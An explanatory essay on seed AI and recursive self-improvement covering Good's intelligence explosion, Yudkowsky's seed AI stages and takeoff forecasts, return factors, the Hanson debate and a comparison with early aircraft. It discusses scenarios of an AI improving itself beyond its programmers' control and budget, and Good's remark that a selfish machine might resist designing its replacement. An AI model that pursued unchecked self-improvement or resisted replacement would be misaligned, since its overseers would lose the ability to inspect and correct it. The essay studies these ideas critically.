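# Seed AI and recursive self-improvement: could a system built to improve itself rapidly pass human-level capability?

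## What a seed AI is and what is claimed for it

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and modify itself, so that each improvement helps it find the next. The argument behind the idea is older than the name. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term still used for growth in AI capability that accelerates because AI is improving AI. Turing had come close to the same idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser,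 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him in 1951 expecting that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates a first version of Good's argument to 1959.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, and doesn't explain how to build one. It also assumes that a better designer will improve the next design by enough to keep the process going. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he judged it more probable than not that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, which suggests he underestimated how hard it would be to build the machine, but is little evidence about what would happen once it existed.

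The seed AI proposal addresses the first of these gaps. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute, suggested that a machine could help build itself while still well below human ability. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves the process that produces its later improvements, and not only its performance on some task. A chess program that plays better after a thousand games has improved only at a task, whereas a program that gets better at writing programs and uses that skill to write its own next version has improved recursively.

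This path might include a takeoff threshold, a level of ability beyond which improvement continues without human programmers. The full claim is that a seed AI could start below human level, cross the threshold, and go far past human capability in a short time. Crossing the threshold and improving quickly are separate claims, because a system might cross it and then improve slowly, or AI might advance very fast while still needing people at every step.

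### Weak and strong self-improvement

Human culture is the obvious precedent for improvement that feeds on itself. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, so the store has grown faster and faster. But human brains have hardly changed in that time, and Yudkowsky describes the acceleration as having run on "essentially constant brainware". He calls this weak self-improvement, in which a fixed outside improver works on a growing store of results. Biological evolution is another case, with mutation and selection as the improver and genes as the store. "Weak" means only that the improver is fixed, and a weakly self-improving process still produced everything from agriculture to quantum mechanics.

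In strong self-improvement, the results of the improver's work make the improver itself more capable. A hypothetical example is a neuroscientist who uses her discoveries to enlarge her own memory, then uses the larger memory to make further discoveries.

The line is less clean in practice than in the definition. When a neural network learns from data that it generated itself, but the rule that adjusts it never changes, the process is weak however good the network becomes. A research team that builds each coding assistant with the help of the last one falls somewhere between the two, since the people stay much the same and their tools do not. (How far AI companies have gone in this direction is a question of measurement.)

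Yudkowsky concluded from the distinction that nobody can count on exponential growth in a seed AI's early stages. The exponential growth of culture came from an improver that was powerful from the start, whereas a young seed AI would be feeble and its programmers would do nearly all the work. He also concluded that the human record doesn't limit growth later, once the improver is itself improving. This seems right, but it means his side can't use the longest record we have of accelerating improvement as evidence for a fast takeoff, any more than critics can use it as evidence against one.

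### The return factor

How far strong self-improvement can go depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose an AI finds a change that makes it 10% better at AI research. With the extra ability it finds a second change worth 5%, then a third worth 2.5%, with each gain half the size of the one before. The gains add up to 17.5% after three rounds and approach a limit of 20%, or a little over 21% if they are compounded. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the one before, the gains run 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

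If the first gain is *a* and each later gain is a constant fraction *q* of the one before, the total is *a*/(1 − *q*). The table gives running totals for a first gain of 10%, with the gains added rather than compounded.

| Size of each follow-on, relative to the one before | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 100% |
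| 1.1 | 33.1% | 159.4% | 572.7% | none |

Ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 produce similar results after three rounds, and an observer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for the other. By the twentieth round, the results are very different.

The return factor, *r*, expresses the same idea as the number of further doublings of capability that follow when one doubling is put back into research. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, though it need not stop, because people can keep contributing new initial improvements. Growth models based on *r* account for time and define research input more precisely, but the threshold is still 1.

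The speed of growth depends on both *r* and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, the average was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he does not intend this as an argument by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. The same arithmetic still applies to AI. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software may complete a round quickly,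 while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for it to be built.

There is also no reason to expect *r* to stay constant. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In the "intelligence fizzle", a pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky contrasts with his own view, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power than the last, and reinvestment soon yields almost nothing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, note that growth in finite systems usually meets frictions and follows an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown at what point automated AI research would slow in this way. So *r* could stay above 1 for a while and later drop below it, and the claim about seed AI would then depend on how capable the system had become by that time.

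### What a system can change

"Modifying itself" can mean very different things for a present-day AI system. The easiest part to alter is the scaffold, the ordinary program around a language model: its prompts, tools, memory and control code. All of this is text, which a language model can write. An edit to the scaffold takes effect the next time the program runs and leaves the model itself unchanged.

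The weights are the numbers inside the neural network that determine its behaviour. The training procedure, which consists of the code, the data and the signals of success or failure, sets them. Changing the procedure can make a much better model, but only after someone has paid for another training run. Genewein and colleagues count AI that selects or writes better training data for the next generation as a form of recursive improvement, and think it plausible that this is already happening. All of this runs on chips, and a better chip design speeds up every other part of the loop once a factory has made the chips.

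The growth rates in the same report give some idea of how much each of these factors matters. The report estimates that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together these multiply to roughly elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. A program that only rewrites software could improve only the last factor, because the other two depend on factories and investors.

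A self-improving system needs an evaluator to determine whether each change is an improvement. The evaluator may be a mathematical proof, the result of a game, a suite of software tests, another model's judgement or a person. If the evaluator is poor, the system can keep modifying itself and get worse.

The seed AI that people imagined around 2000 was a hand-written program that was supposed to read its own code, work out what each part was for, and write something better. An example in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains why a trained network cannot do the same. A thermostat program that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74 keeps the room at 73, but the number 73 may appear nowhere in its code. That knowledge is opaque to the program that contains it. A second program stores "target temperature: 73" as a value it can look up, and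 other software can find that value and change it.

A large neural network is almost entirely of the first kind. It may hold many billions of weights, and none is labelled as a belief, a habit of reasoning or a gap in its mathematics. An AI with access to the file could overwrite any weight, but it lacks a way to tell which ones to change, and by how much, in order to think better. Researchers can find and adjust some individual features inside networks, but this falls far short of being able to read a network like source code.

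The modern loop avoids the obstacle by producing a series of improved models, each built with the help of the one before. An AI writes training code, proposes and runs experiments, or generates data. A training run turns these into the weights of a new model, which the company tests and uses in the next round. This is closer to what Good described than to the self-editing program of 2001. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected machines to design all the later ones. Good (1962) also remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

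The takeoff threshold is also harder to reach for a system that improves by building successors. A hand-written program could in principle rewrite itself on the computer where it already runs, but a neural network needs a data centre to train each new generation. To continue without its programmers, such a system would also have to manage without their budget and their permission, since whoever controls the data centre has a chance to inspect each result and refuse the next run.

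### How fast, and past what level

Writers have used "rapidly" to mean anything from hours to years. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky contrasts a slow takeoff, which takes months or years to reach abilities beyond the human level, with a hard takeoff, which takes weeks or hours (days or hours in his glossary) to reach superintelligence. The two descriptions have different endpoints, so they differ by more than the time spans alone suggest.

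Yudkowsky's figure of "hours" for a hard takeoff comes from a table of safety assumptions. He reasons there like an engineer who designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic because making it too strong does little harm. The table treats a slow takeoff as the cautious assumption for forecasting and a hard takeoff as the cautious assumption for design. The table alone therefore isn't a forecast, though Yudkowsky says a few pages later that he considers an extremely fast takeoff the most likely outcome. "Hours" looks hard to defend for a system whose gains depend on training new models, since large training runs take weeks or months. A system could improve much faster by changing its scaffold, the software around the model, if those changes helped enough.

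"Human-level" is also hard to define because abilities are uneven. Yudkowsky describes a mind as having an "ability surface" with hills and spikes, and present systems fit that description well. Genewein and colleagues cite recent results in which AI ported a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They also allow that a large number of cognitive tasks may still require people. There is no useful answer to whether such a system is above or below human level. The ability that matters for recursive self-improvement is skill at AI research, and a machine could have that skill while remaining very poor at many other tasks.

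Yudkowsky went further and called human-equivalent AI a "chimera". He argued that it would be too great a coincidence if machines built from different materials by different methods stalled at exactly the human level. The argument has some force, but less for a system that learned most of what it can do from human writing, since stalling near the level of its examples would not be a coincidence.

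A faster takeoff increases catastrophic risk mainly by leaving less time to find and correct mistakes. If a flawed system takes years to become dangerous, people can observe it, argue about it, switch it off and build a better one. Yudkowsky says that in a hard takeoff, the first version must have no irreversible errors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, which would have no time for "slow trial and error", and warns of an extreme concentration of power that would be hard to reverse. Power could become concentrated in this way even if the AI did not malfunction. When growth speeds up further growth, a project that starts a few months ahead may gain a lead that others cannot close, giving its owners the advantage whatever their intentions. Good was uneasy about rival machines as early as 1962 and wanted there eventually to be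 only one, under the control of the United Nations.

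## Yudkowsky's seed AI proposal of 2001 and 2002

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", and in the message where he claims to have invented it, he expects the AI to keep redesigning itself until it runs out of hardware or becomes able to invent nanotechnology. His fullest argument for the idea is in Part III of his 2002 paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. The earlier parts set out a theory of how general intelligence works. In Part III, he assumes that somebody has used such a theory to build a general intelligence, however feeble, and considers what might happen next.

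### The argument step by step

1. Programmers build a mind that is general but weak. Its main parts already work together, though each of them is crude.
2. The AI starts to improve small parts of itself. It can't yet understand the whole design, so the programmers give it parts with simple and clear measures of performance, such as how quickly a routine retrieves a concept.
3. Each part that the AI improves becomes partly its own product. Yudkowsky calls this "self-encapsulation".
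4. When the AI becomes more intelligent, through its own work or the programmers', it can go back to those parts and improve them again.
5. As the AI has a hand in more of its parts, each gain in intelligence affects more of the design and can set off a longer chain of further gains.
6. At some unknown point, the improvements that the AI can see at one level of ability are enough to lift it to the next level, where it can see new ones. Progress then continues without the programmers.

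The early steps are modest. Suppose a design has a hundred parts, and the AI has improved five of them. The programmers then give the AI better reasoning, which it uses to rework the same five parts. The whole system runs slightly better, but perhaps not enough to make a third pass worthwhile. Yudkowsky accepts that a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third.

Only the sixth step goes beyond ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky compares it to a row of dominoes, where the size of any one domino matters less than whether each stands close enough to knock over the next. He writes that "we have no idea" where open-ended improvement begins, or how fast progress would be afterwards. His only evidence that it might begin early is that evolution produced general intelligence without foresight. But evolution needed an enormous amount of time, so this is weak evidence about a project that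 has to produce results in years.

Yudkowsky also warns against using self-improvement as a shortcut to building an AI. He argues that it has strong effects only after the AI has general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design, so a project can't start with an unintelligent program and wait for it to bootstrap itself. He allows that a process without general intelligence might in theory produce it, since evolution did, and he admired EURISKO, an early program that modified its own rules. But he still recommends building general intelligence first. His argument therefore doesn't cover most of the difficulty of AI, and it can be sound even if nobody ever builds a system with general intelligence.

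### The stages, and where the list stops

In Part III, Yudkowsky divides the development of a seed AI into stages he calls epochs. The lowest stage on each scale resembles an optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into faster machine code without changing what the code does. The table summarises three of his scales.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
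|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code but leaves the algorithm alone | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Helps no more than an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | Replaces an algorithm with another that does the same simple job | Finds further gains by searching longer, at exponentially rising cost | Improves a handful of parts, too few to speed up the project |
| 3 | Invents and tests new algorithms against simple internal measures | Sees many possible changes, perhaps minor ones; only programmers open up new kinds | Does a significant share, while programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
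| 4 | Invents a process that adds to intelligence in a new way and fits it into the whole | Sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

At the second stage of self-improvement, the computing power needed for further gains grows exponentially, as it does in chess programs that search through possible moves. Each additional move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. A system at this stage can always use more computing power, but doing so soon improves it very little.

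An AI may also advance on one scale without advancing on the others. Yudkowsky points out several times that an AI that can invent an algorithm can't necessarily invent a good one, or one better than the programmers would have written in the same time. We therefore learn very little about how much of the progress comes from an AI by seeing that it can rewrite its own code.

The scale for work ends with the programmers still contributing more than the AI. The scale for self-improvement ends where the AI sometimes opens up new possibilities, and another scale, for overall intelligence, runs from "tool-level" through "prehuman" to "infrahuman". Yudkowsky acknowledges the gap and blames a taboo among AI researchers, whose field had promised human-level machines too often. He then describes the missing stages in ordinary prose, saying that the AI's contribution equals the programmers', then exceeds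 it, and that at some point improvement becomes open-ended. But he describes these stages, which the claim is about, in less detail than the lower ones.

### Planning and self-models

An AI that rewrites itself needs some knowledge of its own workings. Yudkowsky tries to say what would count as such knowledge. A program can contain the word "hamburger" without knowing anything about hamburgers, and an AI called Aisa could likewise contain the word "Aisa" without knowing anything about itself.

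Yudkowsky imagines Aisa observing which rules of thumb it uses and what results they have. From this it learns to predict when it will use a rule. Later it notices that giving a certain process more computing power produces useful thoughts in some situations, and it starts to do this deliberately. By then Aisa has a model of its own thinking that it can use to change that thinking.

This could still be a model of something that happens to be Aisa. Yudkowsky recalls Douglas Lenat, the creator of EURISKO, saying that his later project Cyc knew that there was a thing called Cyc and that Cyc was a computer, but did not know that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky answers that an AI has a full model of itself when modelling itself makes it behave differently than modelling another AI just like it would.

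His main example is planning. If a goal requires actions A, B and C in that order, and each is useless without the others, it makes sense for an AI named Aisa to do A only if it expects to do B and C later. Aisa can predict that a similar AI named Aileen will follow a rule, but it can *decide* to follow the rule itself, and its plan depends on that decision still holding later.

An AI can carry out a plan of this kind without a self-model. The programmers of older planning systems built in the assumption that the system would finish what it started, and people usually assume the same about themselves without thinking. The AI needs a self-model when it reasons about the plan itself, for example about whether it will still be able and willing to do C when the time comes. A seed AI would have an unusual reason to consider this, because step B might change how it makes decisions. If the new version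 no longer has the goal, it will not do C. Yudkowsky assumes "some degree of continuity" between an AI's present and future selves, which is reasonable for most planners but much less safe for one that rewrites itself.

### Why it might not stop at human level

Part III lists many advantages that machine minds could have over human ones. The most obvious is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a computer chip can execute billions of steps in that time, one after another. But the brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel. With Yudkowsky's figure of 100 trillion synapses, a brain at full activity would pass about 20 quadrillion signals a second. A single processor that handled two billion signals a second would take nearly four months to imitate one second of this. Yudkowsky expects simple, routine thinking to run far faster than in humans, but the AI's full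 intelligence to do so only with enough hardware or good enough optimisation.

The next advantage is that an AI, unlike a brain, can make use of added hardware. By the estimates Yudkowsky cites, the capacity of our ancestors' prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years. When computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also attract the money for a computer hundreds of times larger. The comparison shows how quickly an AI's hardware could grow, but it doesn't show that six times the hardware would improve an AI's intelligence as much as the larger cortex improved ours. Yudkowsky considers intelligence to be more software than hardware.

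He also proposes giving the AI a sense for code. The human visual cortex finds edges and objects without conscious effort, but people have nothing like it for software, so Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI that perceived the structure of a program as directly as we see a face might write better software than people while still being less intelligent overall. This matters to his case because it would let the AI overtake its programmers at the one task that matters for self-improvement. Programming was among the first professional skills in which AI became strong, though language models learned it by training on huge amounts of human code, without the purpose-built sense he proposed.

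Other items on the list include sharing memories and skills directly between minds, examining one's own thought processes in detail, and making several coordinated changes at once. Evolution is very bad at coordinated changes. The genetic code has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Yudkowsky argues that evolution can't give the spare words a new use in a complex organism, because such a basic change would ruin almost everything built on it unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A human or artificial programmer can plan such a change. Yudkowsky cautions that the advantages of ordinary software may not carry over to a real AI, which he thinks would be no more like a computer program than a person is like a cell.

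Yudkowsky then makes a simpler argument. If people can build an AI as capable as themselves, that AI should be able to do what they did, which includes improving AI. He calls denying this "biological chauvinism". This is a strong argument against a permanent barrier, but he doesn't account for the number of people involved. A whole team may have spent years on the design, and an AI equal to one member would add only one more worker. To take over the work, it would need to run faster than the team or in many copies, and both require more hardware.

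The claim that a limit exactly at human level would be an astonishing coincidence has a further basis in evolution. Humans did not reach some ceiling and stop there, according to Yudkowsky. Ours was simply the first species intelligent enough to develop science and wonder about its own place, so of course we find ourselves at the level where that becomes possible. Modern humans have also existed for a very short time in evolutionary terms, too short for us to conclude that evolution had finished. (Others support the same point with aircraft, whose speed did not level off at that of birds.)

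This argument gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence stops at the human level, but almost no information about how long AI would take to pass through that level. Yudkowsky says there are "no current grounds" for expecting AI to spend an extended period in the human range, but the absence of such grounds isn't evidence that the period would be short. Progress could be difficult across a wide range of ability, starting below the human level and ending well above it, and it would take no coincidence for human ability to fall within that range.

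### Chalmers and the premise about design ability

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument in a form that makes its central premise easier to see. People build an AI of about human ability, and extending the same methods soon produces one more able than any person. Each AI then designs a better one, as in Good's argument. This works only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

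If this holds, and each AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the AI is more than twice as intelligent as the original after eight generations and more than ten times as intelligent after 25. If design ability instead rises more slowly than intelligence, the gains shrink and intelligence may level off.

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to this part of the case. He counts Chalmers's paper among the leading defences of the idea that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and argues that the idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The premise does need more support than intuition, and it isn't clear what to measure. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so "10% more intelligent" has no meaning on that scale for a machine beyond the human range. A test of the premise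 would have to use a substitute, such as how much useful AI research a system can do in a month.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes less than Chalmers's. The gains don't have to stay proportional, as long as each one is large enough to make the next possible until the AI is well past human ability. But in 2002 he gave no evidence that they would be large enough. He returned to the question in a 2008 debate and in his 2013 paper on the returns to intelligence.

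### The debate with Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the argument on different grounds in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, and that innovators share, sell or copy most of them. On this view, a team with a good idea gains a modest lead, but other teams soon have the idea too, and the whole field advances together. He also thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", the stock of knowledge that a system has to work with.

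Yudkowsky expected a small programming team to find a few deep insights, work on them out of sight, and produce an AI able to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that once the AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in not much more than a week.

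Yudkowsky replied to Hanson with the example of chimpanzees. Their brains have nearly the same architecture as ours, he argued, but they can't compete with people in any branch of science, and no amount of additional knowledge would change that. He concluded that a small improvement in architecture can matter more than any amount of knowledge. He added that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a brain can't be very large.

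The chimpanzee example shows that a modest difference in design can have an enormous effect. It is weaker evidence about how an AI team would find such a design, since the human line took millions of years and an unknown number of small changes. Yudkowsky's own theory of 2002 also seems to support Hanson's position. In it, Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a complex system of many specialised parts and dismisses the search for a single essence, which makes it odd to expect a few insights to be enough. He could answer that the parts are useless until they all work together, so the last few to arrive would produce a sudden jump. That is possible, but the jump would then depend on a long period of accumulation, during which other teams could be accumulating the same parts.

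Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thinks the record since 2008 fits Hanson's side better, because progress in AI has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, while Yudkowsky's scenario required little of either. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked examples that count against Yudkowsky, and that Hanson didn't imagine anything like modern machine learning either. Still, the idea that an AI could take off from a small team's computer in a basement seems to be the part of the scenario that has held up worst, since it can't happen if the AI needs a very large data centre to train its successor.

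Hanson's objection is weaker against recursive self-improvement itself. If AI systems at many companies all speed up AI research, and the results spread between companies, AI across the industry could still improve faster and faster without any single system necessarily getting far ahead of the others.

### The forecast and what became of the project

Yudkowsky intended to build a seed AI himself, and soon. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date of 2010 for a smarter-than-human intelligence, and preferred 2005. These were project goals, and he said they were not predictions. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, posted to a mailing list the following January, Yudkowsky (2001) said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. A reader asked where she could find the development plan, the funding and the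 staff.

That October, Yudkowsky (2001) estimated in *Re: Posthuman Politics* when the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, would occur. His probability curve peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and at 2020. The forecast assumed that no nuclear war or violent revolt against technology would intervene, and that the Singularity Institute would exist. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he put 90% of the probability between 2005 and 2020, called a date of 2050 "absurd", and said he was willing to be judged on this in public. The following January, Yudkowsky (2002) kept the outer range in *Re: When Singularity?* but widened the most likely period to 2008–2015.

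Yudkowsky's forecast failed even though its conditions held. Even a careful forecaster will miss one 90% range in ten, so the miss alone would be forgivable, but Yudkowsky based his range on the belief that he already knew most of what he needed to build the machine. The failed forecast doesn't undermine the argument of Part III, which assumes that somebody has already built a general intelligence.

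*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) placed self-rewriting several stages into the AI's development. The first goals were for the parts to work separately and then combine to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers would plan in advance. Later the AI would learn concepts such as "three billiard balls", and Yudkowsky guessed that it could learn tic-tac-toe at an intermediate stage. At a later stage, it would start to use its general intelligence to rewrite itself, and would replace the programmers' code with its own machine code. He thought the remaining work would then look "more like teaching and less like programming".

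Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff to begin before the AI was as capable as a person. The same message defines a hard takeoff as a rise in intelligence that needs no significant human input and doesn't halt until the AI is well past human level. The definition has no time limit, whereas *Creating Friendly AI*, published two months earlier, gives "weeks or hours". He added that he knew many things that should be sufficient to start a takeoff, but not which were necessary. This worried him because a takeoff might begin before he was ready.

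The institute had launched Flare, a programming language for the project, in July 2001. According to its documentation, which Garfinkel quotes, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. By the time of a 2011 encyclopedia entry on the *Singularity Institute*, Flare was inactive and the institute had turned more of its attention to making AI safe. In about 2005, Yudkowsky was still looking for a few brilliant programmers to build a seed AI from a successor to the 2002 theory. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had changed, though he still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about *human* intelligence. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky looked back on his plans to build the AI, the main fault he discussed was that they had not allowed for how hard and how important it would be to make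 it safe.

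## Early aircraft and birds as an argument about AI

Writers on AI often compare it to flight, a familiar case of people building a machine to do what only animals could do before. Some conclude that a thinking machine doesn't have to work like a brain. Others conclude that an early machine can be worse than the animal in most respects and still matter, or that machines need not stop at the level nature reached. The last conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's argument that human ability is not a natural stopping point. The history of flight supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

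### Copying the natural design

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use flight in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* to explain why AI researchers have put little effort into the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They argue that inventors succeeded at flight once they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics, and that nobody judges an aircraft by whether it could pass for a bird.

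The Wright brothers asked about lift, stability and turning, which follow the same aerodynamic laws for any wing, natural or artificial. In an abstract from Auburn University (2019), Ford argues that the laws of thought likewise apply to any reasoning agent. This claim is much less certain, because engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate whether a wing will lift a given weight but have no comparable theory for calculating whether a design will think.

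The Wrights also studied birds. They steered by warping the wings to increase the lift on one side, much as birds do. According to Smithsonian Magazine (2020), the brothers confirmed the idea by watching vultures circle. Orville Wright compared learning from birds to learning from a magician, since you notice how the trick works only once you know what to look for. This suggests that the brothers used birds more to check their ideas than to find them. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* gives birds more credit. It argues that an aircraft is more like a bird than a blimp, and that AI is likewise more like a brain than an ordinary algorithm.

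Both accounts can be true, because aircraft kept the wing but dropped the flapping and the feathers. A machine can clearly do without much of the natural design, but engineers still have to find out which parts to keep. They can't learn from the history of flight which parts of natural intelligence an AI needs.

### Engine power and the date of the first aircraft

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) uses flight to argue about how soon AI might match people. Kokotajlo imagines two people in the late 1800s, Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

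Kokotajlo had guessed that Shorty would turn out to be right, and an assistant then collected data on historical engines. Their power-to-weight ratio rose over time, and the first aeroplanes flew around when it matched that of bird muscle. In the AI version of the argument, the corresponding point comes when developers can train a neural network the size of a human brain for the length of a human lifetime.

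More engine power makes the design problem easier. A very strong engine can get a clumsy machine into the air, without the excellent wing that a weak engine requires. Kokotajlo's claim is that with more power, more designs will work, so people find one sooner. Some designs would still fail, and Kokotajlo says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have done so even with an engine a hundred times stronger. More compute might help AI researchers in the same way that more power helped aircraft inventors.

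Kokotajlo also argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI must be equally complex. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, so evolution would have favored intricate ways of doing more with a small one. Engineers can build a larger machine instead. Anyone who thinks AI is far off because it lacks some property of the brain therefore has to show that AI needs that property and that researchers won't soon find a way to supply it. He thinks one could make a reasonable case of this kind about learning from few examples, though he isn't convinced by it.

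This is a useful correction to a common argument, but the positive evidence is weak, as Kokotajlo himself says. He would like to know whether flight is typical of cases where people set out to build something that already exists in nature. Fusion power suggests it may not be. Physicists have known for decades that they need to confine a very hot plasma at sufficient density, but they still have no commercial power plant. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once.

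### Poor machines that were still useful

Guzey, in *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, makes fun of people who dismiss AI because it can't do everything a person does. His narrator complains that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can. Planes are "incredibly specialized", he says, so pigeons and hawks will keep their jobs, and he doesn't see how flying machines could change war or travel. (The language model GPT-3 wrote parts of the essay, and Guzey warns that its facts may be wrong.)

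The early figures show that a machine can succeed despite poor energy efficiency. They come from *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research project that looks for evidence about the future of AI. Efficiency here is the total mass in flight multiplied by the distance covered, divided by the energy used. A score of 1 kg·m/J means that one joule carries one kilogram one metre. The last two columns use the middle estimates.

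| Animal or machine | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Share of the albatross's score | Distance per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 100% | 240 m |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 10% | 350,000 m |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 2% | 0.13 m |
| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 17% | 0.083 m |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 28% | 0.0021 m |

The albatross is about 50 times more efficient than the Wright Flyer, or between 23 and 136 times, depending on which ends of the two ranges we compare. Even the butterfly is about five times more efficient than the Flyer. Measured by distance per kilojoule, which doesn't account for the weight carried, the albatross does more than 1,800 times better than the Flyer.

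But the Flyer could carry a person, which no living bird can do. Dividing the score in the second column by the distance in the last gives the mass in flight, which is about 320 kg for the Flyer, 9 kg for the albatross and 290 tonnes for the 747. So from the start, aircraft could carry more weight than birds, even though they used energy very inefficiently. Because people could buy fuel, an aircraft that wasted it could still be worth flying.

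Aircraft took longer to beat birds on speed. The Wrights' first flight had a ground speed of only 6.8 mph, into a strong headwind. A column in the San Mateo Daily Journal compares this with the 4,520 mph that the X-15 research aircraft reached in 1967, which is far faster than any bird can fly.

Birds remain better at manoeuvring. They can turn much faster than aeroplanes, partly because they dip the whole inside wing, according to National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*. UC Davis' *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight* reports that most birds can change the shape of their wings in flight to switch between steady and acrobatic flying. The researcher behind a robot with pigeon-like wings, quoted in Discover, admired how pigeons fly through gusty city air, where aerial robots struggle.

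Guzey's joke is therefore a good argument against requiring AI to match people at everything before it counts as important. It is a weaker argument that a crude AI could start improving itself. Aircraft became important because carrying people and cargo quickly is valuable even if the machine can do nothing else. AI research might be similar, if a system can make up for poor judgement by writing code and running experiments very fast. Or it might be more like hunting in a gusty wind, where being bad at one part of the job ruins the rest. Flight includes both kinds of task, so we would have to look at AI research itself to tell which kind it resembles.

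### Whether machines passed the birds

Aircraft have surpassed birds in speed and payload. The comparison is less clear for energy efficiency. The middle estimate for the 747 is about 14 times that for the Wright Flyer, but the albatross is still 1.7 to 7.7 times as efficient as the 747. AI Impacts concluded in 2020 that evolution was ahead on this measure.

Most of the improvement also came early. The middle estimate rose ninefold between the Flyer in 1903 and the Mustang, a fighter that first flew in 1940. It rose only another 60% by the 747-400, which first flew in 1988. These estimates look more like diminishing returns than steady growth, but I wouldn't fit a curve to them because the aircraft had different purposes and the last two ranges overlap.

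In October 2022, AI Impacts revised the page and reversed its verdict to "engineers beat evolution" because of one new entry, the Airbus Zephyr S. This unmanned solar aircraft scored 111.7 kg·m/J, about 50 times the middle estimate for the albatross and 180 times that for the 747.

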